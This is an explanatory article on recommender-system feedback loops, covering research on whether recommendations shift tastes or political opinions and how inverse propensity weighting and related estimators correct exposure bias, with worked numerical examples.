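A service that runs forever with a finite catalogue must show at least one item infinitely often, and the theorems may then apply to that item. A service can avoid this by limiting how often it shows each item to the same person, but it then needs a steady supply of new items. With five slots and a limit of ten showings per item, for example, it needs one new item every two steps.

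Jiang and colleagues tested this with a pool that started at 100 items and either stayed fixed, grew with the square root of time or grew by five items per step. Over 10,000 steps, the slower growth stopped the drift under the random recommender and almost stopped it under UCB, which has to try every new item. Thompson sampling needed the faster growth. Under the two oracles, the drift continued at both rates. New items help only if the system shows them instead of the user's established favourites.

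The remedy also depends on what counts as an item. Jiang and colleagues allow an item to be a whole category, such as a genre. A video site receives new videos every minute, but it can't keep adding new subjects at a steady rate. If people's interest is in the subject rather than the individual video, new uploads about the same subject don't help.

The model's main limitations, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, are that it has one user, that interest in one item never affects interest in another, and that real interests can't be observed directly. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2022) object in *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* that treating users and items as independent contradicts how most recommenders work, since they predict what someone will like from that person's other choices and those of similar people.

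*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), a newer theoretical paper, drops the assumption of a fixed population of independent items. It analyzes a generative model that retrains on the outputs people pick while their preferences also change. If the model's outputs and people's preferences both start with a strong enough bias towards one output, all the others lose share at a geometric rate until only that one remains. This happens faster when people choose from more options in each round, because the choice is then more selective. The result applies to populations that start near this extreme, so a mild initial preference need not lead to the same outcome.

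### When repetition bores people

A single k can't describe someone who needs a few hearings to enjoy a new kind of music and then gets tired of it. Samsun Knight, an economist at the University of Toronto, models such a listener in "Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste" (*Journal of Cultural Economics*, 2026). In his model, enjoyment rises with familiarity up to a point and then falls. Economists' standard account of acquired taste, which Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy developed in 1988, includes only the rise, as Knight explains in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*.

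A recommender can go wrong with this listener in two ways, and the first is to drop unfamiliar music too soon. Suppose the listener at first plays songs in a new style to the end 20 per cent of the time, and the rate rises by 2 percentage points with each song heard, up to 80 per cent. The rate for familiar music stays at 60 per cent. A trial of five songs records an average of 24 per cent, so the service drops the new style. It would have matched familiar music by the twenty-first song and done better after that. In Knight's model, even a platform that understands how familiarity works will make this mistake if it judges results too soon. Platforms usually run their tests for weeks or months, but a taste for a genre can take years to form.

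The second error is to treat engagement as a measure of fixed quality. The platform plays a good song too often, the listener tires of it, and the platform treats the drop in engagement as evidence that the song was never very good. Knight calls the result a self-confirming equilibrium, because the platform's predictions are accurate as long as its behavior doesn't change. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes a case that Knight calls straddling, in which the platform alternates between a good item that it has worn out and a poor one, and never learns that a rest would restore the good one's appeal. Its rate of trying unfamiliar items eventually falls to zero.

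In the podcast example in the first section, the system's choices also kept it from detecting its mistake, but showing the neglected podcast a few times would have corrected the estimate. Knight's platform could try an unfamiliar style a few times, record the listener's response correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion, because the listener doesn't like the style yet.

Across 1,000 trials of Knight's simulation, moderate prediction errors improved listeners' long-run enjoyment, and large errors reduced it. The errors gave listeners a break from favourites they had tired of and introduced them to unfamiliar music. Jiang and colleagues found that a little noise made the outcome worse, but they measured how far people's interests moved, while Knight measured enjoyment. A listener coming to love a new genre would therefore be a benefit by Knight's measure but drift by theirs.

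Knight used no human participants, so the model shows what follows from an inverted U but not whether listeners on real platforms have one. Psychological research going back to the 1960s supports the idea. Knight's main example is hip-hop, which began at parties in the Bronx in 1973 and took about two decades to become the best-selling genre in America. It illustrates the time scale, but nobody can test whether the genre would have died if a recommender had chosen what people heard in the 1970s.

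Field experiments have produced mixed results on how people respond to familiar and unfamiliar things. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) presents a measure of curiosity that peaks when an item is moderately different from what a person has already consumed. In an experiment at a large video-streaming platform, a recommender that used this measure increased engagement over the platform's existing system, which fits an inverted U. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025), however, reports an experiment with more than 2.1 million users of WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. In every experimental group, people who saw an article were more likely to click on it if it was redundant or less diverse in content.

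The results may be compatible, since the best amount of novelty could well differ between news articles and films. Neither result shows a change in taste, because both experiments measured what people clicked or watched. People may prefer articles like those they have read before because reading them created the interest, or because they were already interested and chose those articles for that reason.

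### Narrower viewing without new tastes

To test directly whether recommendations change tastes, researchers would randomly assign people to different recommendations, then offer everyone the same choices and see whether the groups still chose differently, and for how long. Studies seldom include the second step. The Spotify podcast experiment in the previous section came close, because both groups saw the same things elsewhere in the app. The differences between the groups shrank soon after the experiment ended, but they should have persisted if the personalised shelf had caused a lasting change in taste.

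Most other evidence concerns exposure or behaviour. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis of the film-rating site MovieLens by Nguyen and colleagues. Over time, the site recommended a less diverse set of films, and the films that users engaged with became less diverse too. Jiang and colleagues took this as a reason to ask whether people's interests naturally tend to degenerate. But recommendations can narrow in this way even when tastes don't change.

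Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020), in *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, produced the same pattern in a simulation based on MovieLens data. They fitted a matrix factorisation model to 94,157 ratings by 1,000 users. In each round, simulated users accepted up to 100 recommended films and gave each one the rating the system had predicted, and the system then retrained. They described films by 1,128 tags, such as "futuristic" or "humorous", and measured diversity as the average distance between pairs of films. This distance fell by about 7 per cent, from 6.75 before the recommendations began to 6.30 by the tenth round.

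These simulated users could not develop new tastes, since they only fed the system's own estimates back to it. But by the fortieth round, the recommendations to one of them looked like those for a devotee of science fiction and war films, and someone who saw only the log might conclude that the user had become one. Noordeh and colleagues also tried to widen a single user's recommendations by changing that user's ratings, for example by adding high ratings for films unlike those in the user's history, but none of their attempts made a significant difference.

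Xu and colleagues give a mathematical version of the same point. Suppose a recommender looks at a person's last three films and suggests only genres that appear among them, and the person always accepts. After horror, comedy, comedy, it might suggest another comedy. The last three films are then all comedies, so it will never suggest horror again. Xu and colleagues prove that a person who always follows such a recommender is certain to end up with a single genre eventually. If the person sometimes chooses freely, and every genre has some chance of being chosen, then the person never gets stuck permanently in one genre. The proof does not involve any change in what the person likes.

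Behaviour can also shift in the opposite direction while tastes stay fixed. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment at Netflix in which better recommendations moved both the titles on offer and the titles people watched towards the middle of the popularity range. In the paper's model, each viewer has a best title that never changes. A better system changes what people watch because it is more likely to recommend that title instead of a popular default, and viewers are more likely to watch a title when it is recommended.

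### Opinions on YouTube

The fear that recommenders change people is strongest in politics. Critics have particularly targeted YouTube, describing "rabbit holes" in which the site radicalises viewers by leading them to more and more extreme videos. That would require YouTube to offer increasingly extreme videos, viewers to choose them, and the videos to change viewers' opinions. Researchers have tested each of these separately.

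Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used bots to study what YouTube offers. Each bot first watched the videos that a real person had watched, so that YouTube would treat the bot like that person. Some bots then continued along the person's actual path. The rest switched to one of three fixed rules, choosing the top video in the sidebar, a random sidebar video or a random homepage video.

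On average, bots that left the choice to YouTube watched less partisan content than the real users had gone on to watch, and the difference was largest for heavy consumers of partisan videos. When bots in a related test switched from partisan to moderate videos, the sidebar stopped reflecting the old preference after about 30 videos, whatever the earlier history, while the homepage adjusted more gradually. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences, and that recommendations have a moderating effect if they have any.

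The experiment measured exposure, and it is good evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommender was steering typical partisan viewers toward more extreme videos. It can't show whether videos change tastes, because bots don't have tastes. It also takes each person's preferences as they were when the bots diverged. Years of earlier recommendations might have partly shaped those preferences, but the comparison would still treat them as the person's own.

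In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested people instead of bots. They built a site that resembled YouTube and stocked it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In each of three experiments, about 2,500 Americans watched an assigned video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. Two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched for some participants, and three did for the rest. Participants answered questions about their opinions a week before the session and again right after it. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

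Compared with the balanced list, the slanted recommendations raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 among conservatives. The choices of someone picking at random from the slanted list would also have shifted by about 12 points. The change in viewing was therefore no larger than the change in the list alone would produce, so it is no evidence that anyone's preferences had changed. People favoured their own side by only 4 to 5 points more than random choice would give.

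Opinions hardly moved in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, who scored them from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and could reliably detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04. Most of the estimated effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions came from the third experiment, on the minimum wage. Compared with balanced recommendations, slanted ones left conservatives 0.03 further to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 further to the right. For scale, the average would shift by 0.04 if 16 per cent of people moved one step on every five-point question in the gun-control survey.

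These null results are informative because some of the videos could change opinions. Moderates' opinions differed depending on whether their first video was liberal or conservative, and the estimated differences were two or three times the smallest recommendation effect the experiments could reliably detect. Liu and colleagues had assigned that first video, so moderates had to watch at least 30 seconds of a video they might never have picked. Adding one more like-minded video to a list of four is a much weaker intervention because people can ignore it.

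In a fourth experiment, participants could not choose what to watch. They saw a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more so, to imitate a rabbit hole. Across all four experiments, which had 8,883 participants, Liu and colleagues found no substantial polarising effect of the kind critics had predicted. They also analysed real recommendations collected from YouTube and found that extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

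Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects on small, vulnerable groups or effects that take months or years. They studied two familiar political issues, and opinions on a less familiar subject may be easier to change. Someone could also acquire a taste for political videos without changing their mind on any policy, such as the minimum wage, and the opinion survey wouldn't measure that change.

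The long-term effect depends on whether small shifts last. These experiments would not detect a single session that moved someone by 0.005 on the opinion scale. Forty such sessions spread over a year would move that person by 0.2, a fifth of the scale, if every shift were permanent, but would leave almost no trace if each wore off within a few days. In Jiang and colleagues' model, interest in an item changes only when the system shows it. Nothing fades between showings, so even a tiny effect accumulates for as long as the showings continue.

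The limited evidence from longer studies does not suggest a large accumulated effect. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Haroon and colleagues that followed more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users over time. Nudges led these users to consume more news, and a more balanced mix of it, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. People might respond differently to years of one-sided recommendations, though. Among the other studies that Liu and colleagues review, a few found that online content had polarising effects, several large experiments found none, and at least one suggested that shielding people from opposing views can help, because those views sometimes provoke a backlash.

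## How does inverse propensity weighting correct for what was shown?

Inverse propensity weighting (IPW) corrects for exposure bias by weighting each recorded response by one divided by its propensity, the probability that the system showed the item. A click on an item the system rarely shows therefore counts for more than a click on one it shows often. Pollsters do much the same when few young people answer the phone, giving more weight to those who do answer so that they also represent those who didn't.

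### A log that favours the worse song

Suppose again that listeners click song A 50 per cent of the time when they see it, and song B 60 per cent. On each of 1,000 visits, a service shows one song, choosing A with a probability of 0.9 and B with a probability of 0.1. On average, the log will contain 900 showings of A with 450 clicks, and 100 showings of B with 60 clicks. A looks more than seven times as appealing as B if we compare only the number of clicks.

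IPW divides each song's clicks by its propensity, which gives 450 / 0.9 = 500 for A and 60 / 0.1 = 600 for B. These are the clicks each song would have received if the service had shown it on all 1,000 visits, so B correctly ranks above A.

Counting clicks per showing would have worked just as well here, but only because every visitor had the same chance of seeing B. When a recommender personalises, that chance differs between visitors. Suppose half the visits come from folk fans, who click B 90 per cent of the time, and half from other people, who click it 30 per cent of the time, so the average is still 60 per cent. The service shows B on 18 per cent of the fans' visits and 2 per cent of the others'. B still gets 100 showings, but 90 of them go to fans. It gets 81 clicks from fans and 3 from everyone else, and this rate of 84 per cent greatly overstates how it would do with the whole audience.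 Dividing each group's clicks by that group's propensity gives 81 / 0.18 + 3 / 0.02 = 450 + 150, or 600 clicks per thousand visits again.

### Why the weights cancel the bias

Training a recommender means minimising a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Suppose there are U users and I items, and let δ(u, i) be the error in the prediction for user u and item i, such as the squared difference between the predicted rating and the one the user would give. Engineers would like to minimise the average error over every pair:

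L = (1 / UI) × Σ δ(u, i)

They can't compute this, because they have no response for most pairs. Let O(u, i) be 1 if the log contains a response for the pair and 0 if it doesn't, and let p(u, i) be the probability that it is 1. (If users respond to everything the system shows, this is the propensity as defined earlier. With ratings, it also includes the user's decision to rate.) The weighted loss uses only the recorded pairs:

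L_IPW = (1 / UI) × Σ O(u, i) × δ(u, i) / p(u, i)

Now imagine running the same random policy many times on the same users. The errors δ stay fixed from one run to the next, and only O varies. Since O is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its average value is p. The p in the numerator cancels the p in the denominator:

E[L_IPW] = (1 / UI) × Σ p(u, i) × δ(u, i) / p(u, i) = (1 / UI) × Σ δ(u, i) = L

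So the weighted loss is right on average, although the value from any single log may be too high or too low. Schnabel and colleagues note that this is true even if showing one item affects the chance of showing another, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages.

Zhu, Ma and Li (2023), in *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems*, give an example with four users and four films. The users would give five stars in eight of the 16 pairings and one star in the other eight. A model that predicts five stars for everything has a squared error of 0 on the first eight and 16 on the rest, so its true loss is 8. Five-star ratings have a 3/4 chance of appearing in the log and one-star ratings have a 1/4 chance, so the log holds six five-star ratings and two one-star ratings. The unweighted average error is 2 × 16 / 8 = 4, half the true loss. Inverse propensity weighting divides each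 logged error by the rating's chance of appearing, so the two one-star errors each count four times, and averaging over all 16 pairings gives 4 × 2 × 16 / 16 = 8.

### What the proof requires

The proof depends on three conditions. One is that every pair has a propensity above zero, which statisticians call positivity. A pair with a propensity of zero never enters the log, so there is nothing to weight. The greedy service described earlier violates this condition once it abandons the better song after one unlucky showing. The calculation gives the engineers no warning that the loss leaves such pairs out. The requirement is weaker if they only want to estimate how well a particular new policy would perform. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues explain in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (2026) that, in this case, only the items the new policy might show need a propensity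 above zero under the logging policy.

The propensities also have to be correct, or nearly so. If an engineer uses an estimate p̂ in place of the true p, the expected loss counts each pair's error p / p̂ times instead of once. Mistakes about small propensities distort the estimates most. If B's propensity is 0.1 but the engineer thinks it is 0.2, the engineer will credit B with only 300 clicks per thousand and conclude that A is better. A mistake of the same size about A's propensity would change A's total by 10 to 13 per cent.

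When users do some of the choosing, engineers have to estimate the propensities from facts such as a person's age and location or an item's popularity. This works only if those facts capture everything that affects both whether a person encounters an item and how they respond to it. A friend's recommendation, for example, could affect both without appearing in the log. Zhu and colleagues call this requirement conditional unconfoundedness and note that it can't be tested from the data. But rough estimates can still be useful. When Schnabel and colleagues deliberately made their propensity estimates worse in a simulation, the weighted estimates of prediction error were never less accurate than the unweighted ones.

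The remaining condition, called no-carry-over, is that a user's response to an item doesn't depend on anything the system showed earlier, to that user or to anyone else. It is easy to miss because it has no symbol of its own. The proof assumes it by treating δ(u, i) as a fixed number. Zhu and colleagues list one part of it, that showing items to one person must not affect another person's ratings. But it also fails if 900 showings of A change how much people like A or B.

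### Tests with randomly assigned items

In the film-rating test from the first section, the visible ratings made the better set of predictions look worse. Weighting corrected this. Across 50 random draws of which ratings to reveal, the weighted estimates of the two sets' average errors matched the true values, 0.026 and 0.102 stars. But Schnabel and colleagues had chosen the propensities themselves.

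Testing the method on real people requires some responses without exposure bias. Ratings held back from an ordinary log have the same bias as the rest, so Schnabel and colleagues used two datasets in which people had also rated items picked at random. In the first, from Yahoo, 15,400 users gave over 300,000 ratings to songs they had chosen themselves, and 5,400 of them also rated ten random songs each. For the second, the researchers paid 290 online workers to browse a simulated shop with 300 coats and find the one they most wanted to buy. Each worker then rated 24 of the coats they had looked at and 16 random ones.

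Their method is ordinary matrix factorisation, except that each error in the training loss is multiplied by 1 / p̂. They trained it on ratings of items people chose themselves and tested it on ratings of randomly chosen items.

| Dataset | Measure of error | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo songs | Average error (stars) | 1.154 | 0.810 |
| Yahoo songs | Average squared error | 1.891 | 0.989 |
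| Coats | Average error (stars) | 0.920 | 0.860 |
| Coats | Average squared error | 1.202 | 1.093 |

Weighting cut the squared error by 48 per cent for songs but by only 9 per cent for coats. The difference may come partly from how Schnabel and colleagues estimated the propensities. For the songs, they assumed that the chance of a rating appearing depended only on its number of stars, and they estimated that chance from 5 per cent of the random ratings (about 2,700), which the unweighted method did not have. For the coats, they used only facts about the shoppers and products, such as age group, colour and whether the shop had promoted the coat. Most companies would be closer to the coat case, unless they were willing to show some people random items.

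### When one click counts for a thousand

A weighted estimate is right on average, but it can be far off in any one log. In the original example, chance variation in B's showings and clicks gives its total of 600 a standard error of about 75, compared with about 17 for A, which had 900 showings. The weighted totals would still put the two songs in the wrong order roughly one time in ten.

The problem gets much worse as propensities shrink. If the service showed B on only one visit in a thousand, each click would count as 1,000. After 1,000 visits, B's weighted total would be zero more than half the time, and otherwise at least 1,000. The total would average 600 over many repetitions, but no single total would be close to that. A model trained on such a log may base its estimate of an item on one person's accidental click.

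The simplest fix is clipping, which caps the weights or, equivalently, sets a minimum propensity. This reduces the estimate's variance but reintroduces some of the bias. With a cap of 5, B's standard error halves, but its total also falls to 300, and A looks better again. Engineers accept some bias when it reduces variance enough, and Schnabel and colleagues proved a bound on the final prediction error which implies that overestimating small propensities can help. In *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, Raja and Vats (2025) used a softer version, adding a penalty for large weights to the training loss, and found that it made early training more stable.

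Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of visits. Suppose that by chance the service shows B 120 times instead of the expected 100 and gets 72 clicks. The ordinary weighted total is 720, which is too high because B was shown more often than expected. The weights of those 120 showings add up to 1,200, and 720 / 1,200 gives the correct rate of 0.60. The method introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows.

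Doubly robust estimation starts with a model's prediction for every visit and uses weighting only to correct the model's errors. Suppose a model predicts that listeners click B 55 per cent of the time, or 550 times in 1,000 visits. On the 100 visits when the service showed B, the model predicted 55 clicks and there were 60. Dividing the 5 extra clicks by 0.1 gives a correction of 50, which raises the estimate to 600. The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is right on average if either the model or the propensities are right. If the model had correctly predicted 60 per cent, there would be no extra clicks to weight, so an incorrect propensity would not change the estimate. If both are wrong, the estimate will usually be wrong. In this example, self-normalisation and doubly robust estimation would each reduce B's standard error from about 75 to about 49.

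Which repair matters most depends on whether the error comes mainly from variance or bias. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) compares ways of estimating from a log how well a new way of ranking items would do. In one condition, the weighted estimator had a mean squared error of 314.8, nearly all of it from variance. Self-normalisation cut this to 10.6, even though the part due to bias rose from 1.0 to 4.0. It also cut the doubly robust estimator's error from 128.3 to 6.6. In another condition, with 32,000 logged examples, bias caused most of the weighted estimator's error of 1.5. Self-normalisation reduced this error only to 1.4, while switching to the doubly robust estimator reduced it to 0.11.

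Shashank Gupta's thesis, *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025), derives a formula for the best constant to subtract from every response before weighting and add back afterwards. In simulations of recommendation, using this constant gave more accurate estimates of a policy's value than either self-normalisation or the usual doubly robust method. None of these methods can provide evidence about items with a propensity of zero, although a doubly robust estimate will use its model's predictions for them.

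### The correction on YouTube

The Chen and colleagues who worked on YouTube's recommender applied the same idea to a catalogue of millions of videos. They were training a new policy, so they wanted to know how well that policy would do if it were choosing. The weight for this purpose is a ratio:

weight = probability that the new policy shows the item / probability that the logging policy showed it

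If a new policy would show songs A and B equally often, A's weight is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and B's is 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. The weighted clicks total 250 + 300 = 550 per thousand visits, which is what the new policy would get. Chen and colleagues estimated the denominator by training a second output of their neural network to predict which video YouTube's mixture of recommenders would choose.

In a small simulation, ten items have rewards from 1 to 10, and the logging policy shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without inverse propensity weighting, the new policy learns to show each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by its past exposure. It shows the items with rewards of 5 and 6 most often, about 14 per cent of the time each. It shows the best item less than 5 per cent of the time, the same as the worst. With the weighting, the policy learns to choose the best item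 every time.

Chen and colleagues then tested the correction on live users, in a model that nominates videos for a separate system to rank. The correction nearly tripled the share of nominations that came from outside the videos the old model most favoured. Total viewing time showed no statistically significant change, but the number of videos people viewed rose by 0.53 per cent. Chen and colleagues took the increase as a sign that people were enjoying the site more. That is possible, but people were watching more videos in about the same total time, so they spent slightly less time on each one, which could also mean that they gave up on more of them.

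Adapting the correction to a page with many videos produced a larger gain. The standard version trains the policy to put nearly all its probability on the single best video, which is wasteful when the page has room for others. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight by K(1 − π)^(K−1), where π is the new policy's probability of choosing the video and K is the number of draws used to fill the page. With K = 16, the multiplier is close to 16 for a video the policy hardly ever chooses. It falls to about 0.6 when π is 0.2, because the video is then almost certain to appear on the page and promoting it further would add little. This version increased viewing time by 0.85 per cent over the standard correction, while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16 per cent.

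Two other live tests support the points about variance and positivity. The production model capped its weights at e³, or about 20. Raising the cap to e⁵, about 148, reduced viewing time by 0.52 per cent, presumably because the model learned too much from a few lucky clicks. In the other test, YouTube chose some of the recommendations for some users by drawing at random from the most likely videos, then trained a model on the results. Viewing time rose by 0.07 per cent, although only 5 per cent of users had contributed the exploratory data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the gains from successive tests can't be added together, because YouTube tested each improvement against a system that already included the earlier ones.

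These experiments are good evidence that propensity weighting can work at a very large scale, but they don't show that it recovered people's true tastes. YouTube had no random test set like Yahoo's, and how long people watch is not quite the same as what they like. The main test of the correction followed the retraining loop only briefly, for several days, and nearly all the training data still came from the old model because only a small group of users saw the new recommendations. Chen and colleagues also weighted only the current choice. A full correction would account for how a different policy leads users into different situations, but it would multiply many ratios together, and the variance would be huge.

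### Correcting every round of the loop

In a retraining loop, data from different rounds are not independent, but most recommenders pool the data and train as if each round were a separate experiment. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) shows how to weight the pooled data to correct for this dependence.

The argument starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In each round, the recommendations and the users' true preferences both affect the ratings the system collects. The recommendations and ratings together determine the system's new estimate of everyone's preferences, which determines the next round's recommendations.

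In this graph, past data can influence the next recommendation only through the system's latest estimate. The system turns that estimate into recommendations, so it can calculate the probability of each one. Krauth and colleagues therefore weight every rating by 1 / P(item shown in round s | estimate after round s − 1). Whatever happened in earlier rounds, each user and item then has the same expected contribution in the new round as if exposure had not depended on the past. Engineers don't need to guess these probabilities from people's age or location, because the system already has the estimate that determines them.

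Weighting interrupts the loop in the two-song example. If the service divides the next day's showings in proportion to raw clicks from the first 1,000 visits, A gets 450 / 510, or 88 per cent of them. If it uses the weighted totals, A gets 500 / 1,100, or 45 per cent, so the second day's propensities are 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B. Without random variation, A would then get about 227 clicks and B about 327. Dividing these by the new propensities gives 500 and 600 again, so A's large head start in exposure no longer affects the estimates.

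Many services never recommend the same item to someone twice, so an item's propensity for that user falls to zero once they have shown it. Krauth and colleagues deal with this by reusing the response from the round in which the user did see the item. This is valid only if the user would respond to the item the same way in any round, which their theorem explicitly assumes. The theorem also requires that each item had some chance of being shown to each user in at least one round.

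They tested the method, CAFL (causal adjustment for feedback loops), only in simulations. In one with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, matrix factorisation with no correction had a mean squared error of 2.001. Weighting items by their overall popularity, a common shortcut, barely reduced the error, to 1.990. An earlier correction for feedback loops, by Pan and colleagues, reduced it to 1.896, and CAFL reduced it to 1.818, about 9 per cent below the uncorrected figure. In most of their other tests, a model trained on randomly chosen items was still more accurate than CAFL.

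CAFL had mixed effects on homogenisation. In a simulation based on real film ratings, it made the recommendations to different users less alike. In a version of Chaney and colleagues' simulated community, both CAFL and learning from random data made them more alike than the uncorrected system did. Removing the effects of the feedback loop therefore doesn't always restore variety. Krauth and colleagues suggest that the assumptions built into matrix factorisation, and the amount of data it has, can matter more than feedback.

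Krauth and colleagues' graph has a single node for users' true preferences. Arrows run from it to the ratings in every round, and none run into it, so by assumption nothing the system shows can change what people want. The paper also sketches an extension in which preferences vary over time, but they depend on the date, not on the recommendations a user has received. The extension could describe a listener who likes different music in December, but not one who came to like jazz because the service kept playing it.

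When tastes are stable, weighting can turn a record of how people responded to a skewed selection into an estimate of how they would respond to anything that had a real chance of being shown. The estimate improves as the log grows. But weighting changes only the system's estimates, not its rule for choosing what to show. A service that corrects its estimates of A and B and then shows only B will have restored the right order, but it will also have given A a propensity of zero. If it has made a mistake about A, or if a new song arrives and isn't shown, the next log will contain no responses to that song to weight. The correction keeps working only as long as the service continues to show people some things other than those it predicts they will like best.

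## Why can weighting not recover what people would otherwise have wanted?

Inverse propensity weighting estimates responses that are missing from a log. Its proof assumes that earlier exposure doesn't change those responses, so a listener would click a song at the same rate however often the service had played it before. If repeated plays do change that rate, weighting still corrects for the skew in what the service offered, but it estimates people's tastes after the exposure rather than the tastes they would have had without the exposure.

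### A second log of the same two songs

In the previous section's log, the service showed song A on 90 per cent of 1,000 visits and song B on the rest. Listeners clicked A 50 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent of the time, and weighting correctly put B ahead. Suppose the service goes on showing the songs in these proportions for several months. Hearing A so often makes listeners fonder of it and a little less interested in B, and the click rates move to 0.70 for A and 0.55 for B. If the service had shown the songs equally often, the rates would have stayed at 0.50 and 0.60. (These numbers are invented, and the experiments described earlier give little sign of shifts this large.)

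The service then records another 1,000 visits. On average, the second log contains 900 showings of A with 630 clicks, and 100 showings of B with 55 clicks. Dividing the clicks by the propensities gives 630 / 0.9 = 700 clicks per thousand for A and 55 / 0.1 = 550 for B. Both figures are correct for listeners as they now are, and A's is higher.

| | Click rate for A | Click rate for B |
|---|---|---|
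| First log, weighted | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Second log, weighted | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Both logs pooled, weighted | 0.60 | 0.575 |
| Second period, if exposure had been balanced | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Engineers usually pool their logs because more data reduces variance. Here the pooled rates don't describe listeners in either period. They put A slightly ahead, which was false in the first period and understates A's lead in the second.

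Weighting can't help with the last row of the table. An engineer could count some of the second log's 900 showings of A ten times and ignore others. As long as the choice doesn't depend on whether the listener clicked, the expected rate is still 0.70, because every listener in the log has had the same months of heavy exposure. If the log contained a few clicks from people who had heard A less often, the engineer could give those clicks large weights, but it contains none.

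The first log contains the right numbers only because the example stipulates that balanced exposure would have left tastes unchanged. The service's engineers couldn't know that, so they couldn't rely on the first log. If A were a Christmas song and the second log came from December, listeners would have clicked it 70 per cent of the time whatever the service had played in the autumn. Both logs would be unchanged, but the last row of the table would read 0.70 and 0.55.

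In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023) call a change passive if it comes from outside causes, such as the season, active if it results from the system's own past actions, and hybrid if both are at work. Hybrid change is probably the usual case for a recommender.

### Responses to a whole history

Let a_t be the song that the service shows a listener at step t. Ordinary weighting treats the listener's response as Y(a_t), which depends only on the current song. If exposure changes tastes, the response is instead Y_t(a_1, …, a_t), which depends on every song the service has shown so far.

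Statisticians face this problem in experiments that switch a city or market back and forth between two versions of a service. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company testing a new way to set fares. With two versions and four periods, there are 16 possible sequences, and the city experiences only one. If a recommender shows a listener one of two songs on each of ten occasions, there are 1,024 possible sequences.

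Ordinary weighting needs the no-carry-over condition from the previous section, which *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) states formally for experiments of this kind. The two-song example violates this condition because the click rate for a song depends on the listener's history. A listener whose history is mostly A clicks A at a rate of 0.70, while a listener with a balanced history clicks it at a rate of 0.50.

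The algebra shows where the correction stops. Let h be a listener's history before step t, and let P(h) be the probability that the logging policy produced that history. Suppose the engineer divides each click on A by the correct probability that the service would show A at step t. The average result is

Σ P(h) × (click rate for A after history h)

with the sum running over all possible histories. Dividing by the propensity has removed the policy's influence on the latest choice, but its influence on the earlier ones is still there in P(h). If the policy nearly always produces histories full of A, the estimate describes people with histories full of A.

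Krauth and colleagues' method, which corrects every round of the retraining loop, has the same limit because it also assumes that what the system shows people doesn't change what they want.

Bojinov and colleagues define a middle case between no carry-over and unlimited carry-over, in which only the current step and the m steps before it matter. They note that the effect of surge pricing on a ride-hailing platform typically disappears within an hour or two, depending on the size of the city. An experimenter can allow for an effect that short. Choosing m is much harder for music, because a listener may tire of a song in a week and take years to acquire a taste for a genre.

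### Weights that change with the date

Some methods let tastes change over time. In *It Is Different When Items Are Older*, Huang, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2022) note that recommenders usually give each pair of user and item a single propensity for the whole time the data covers. They prove, with an example of one user, one film and two periods, that this static weight is biased when both selection and tastes change.

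Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that the log contains the user's rating from each period, and let L₁ and L₂ be the errors in the system's predictions for those periods. The system ought to minimise the plain average, (L₁ + L₂) / 2. The static propensity is the chance that a rating appears in at least one period, p = p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂. Weighting by it gives an expected loss of

½ × (p₁/p × L₁ + p₂/p × L₂)

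Suppose p₁ is 0.5 and p₂ is 0.1, so p is 0.55. The first period's error counts 0.91 times and the second period's only 0.18 times. If the user would give the film five stars when it is new and three when it is old, a single prediction of four stars has the smallest average squared error, but the static loss is smallest at about 4.7. In this example, the bias would disappear if either the propensities or the ratings were the same in both periods.

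Huang and colleagues' method, DANCER, corrects this by giving each period its own propensity. Dividing the first period's error by 0.5 and the second's by 0.1 makes each count once on average.

They tested its premises on 100,836 MovieLens ratings by 610 users, sorting the ratings into seven bands by the age of the film. Models that accounted for a film's age were generally better at predicting which films people would rate and how many stars they would give. The difference in predicted stars was larger after weighting. Huang and colleagues suggest that people seldom watch an old film unless they already expect to like it, which would hide some of the decline in its appeal.

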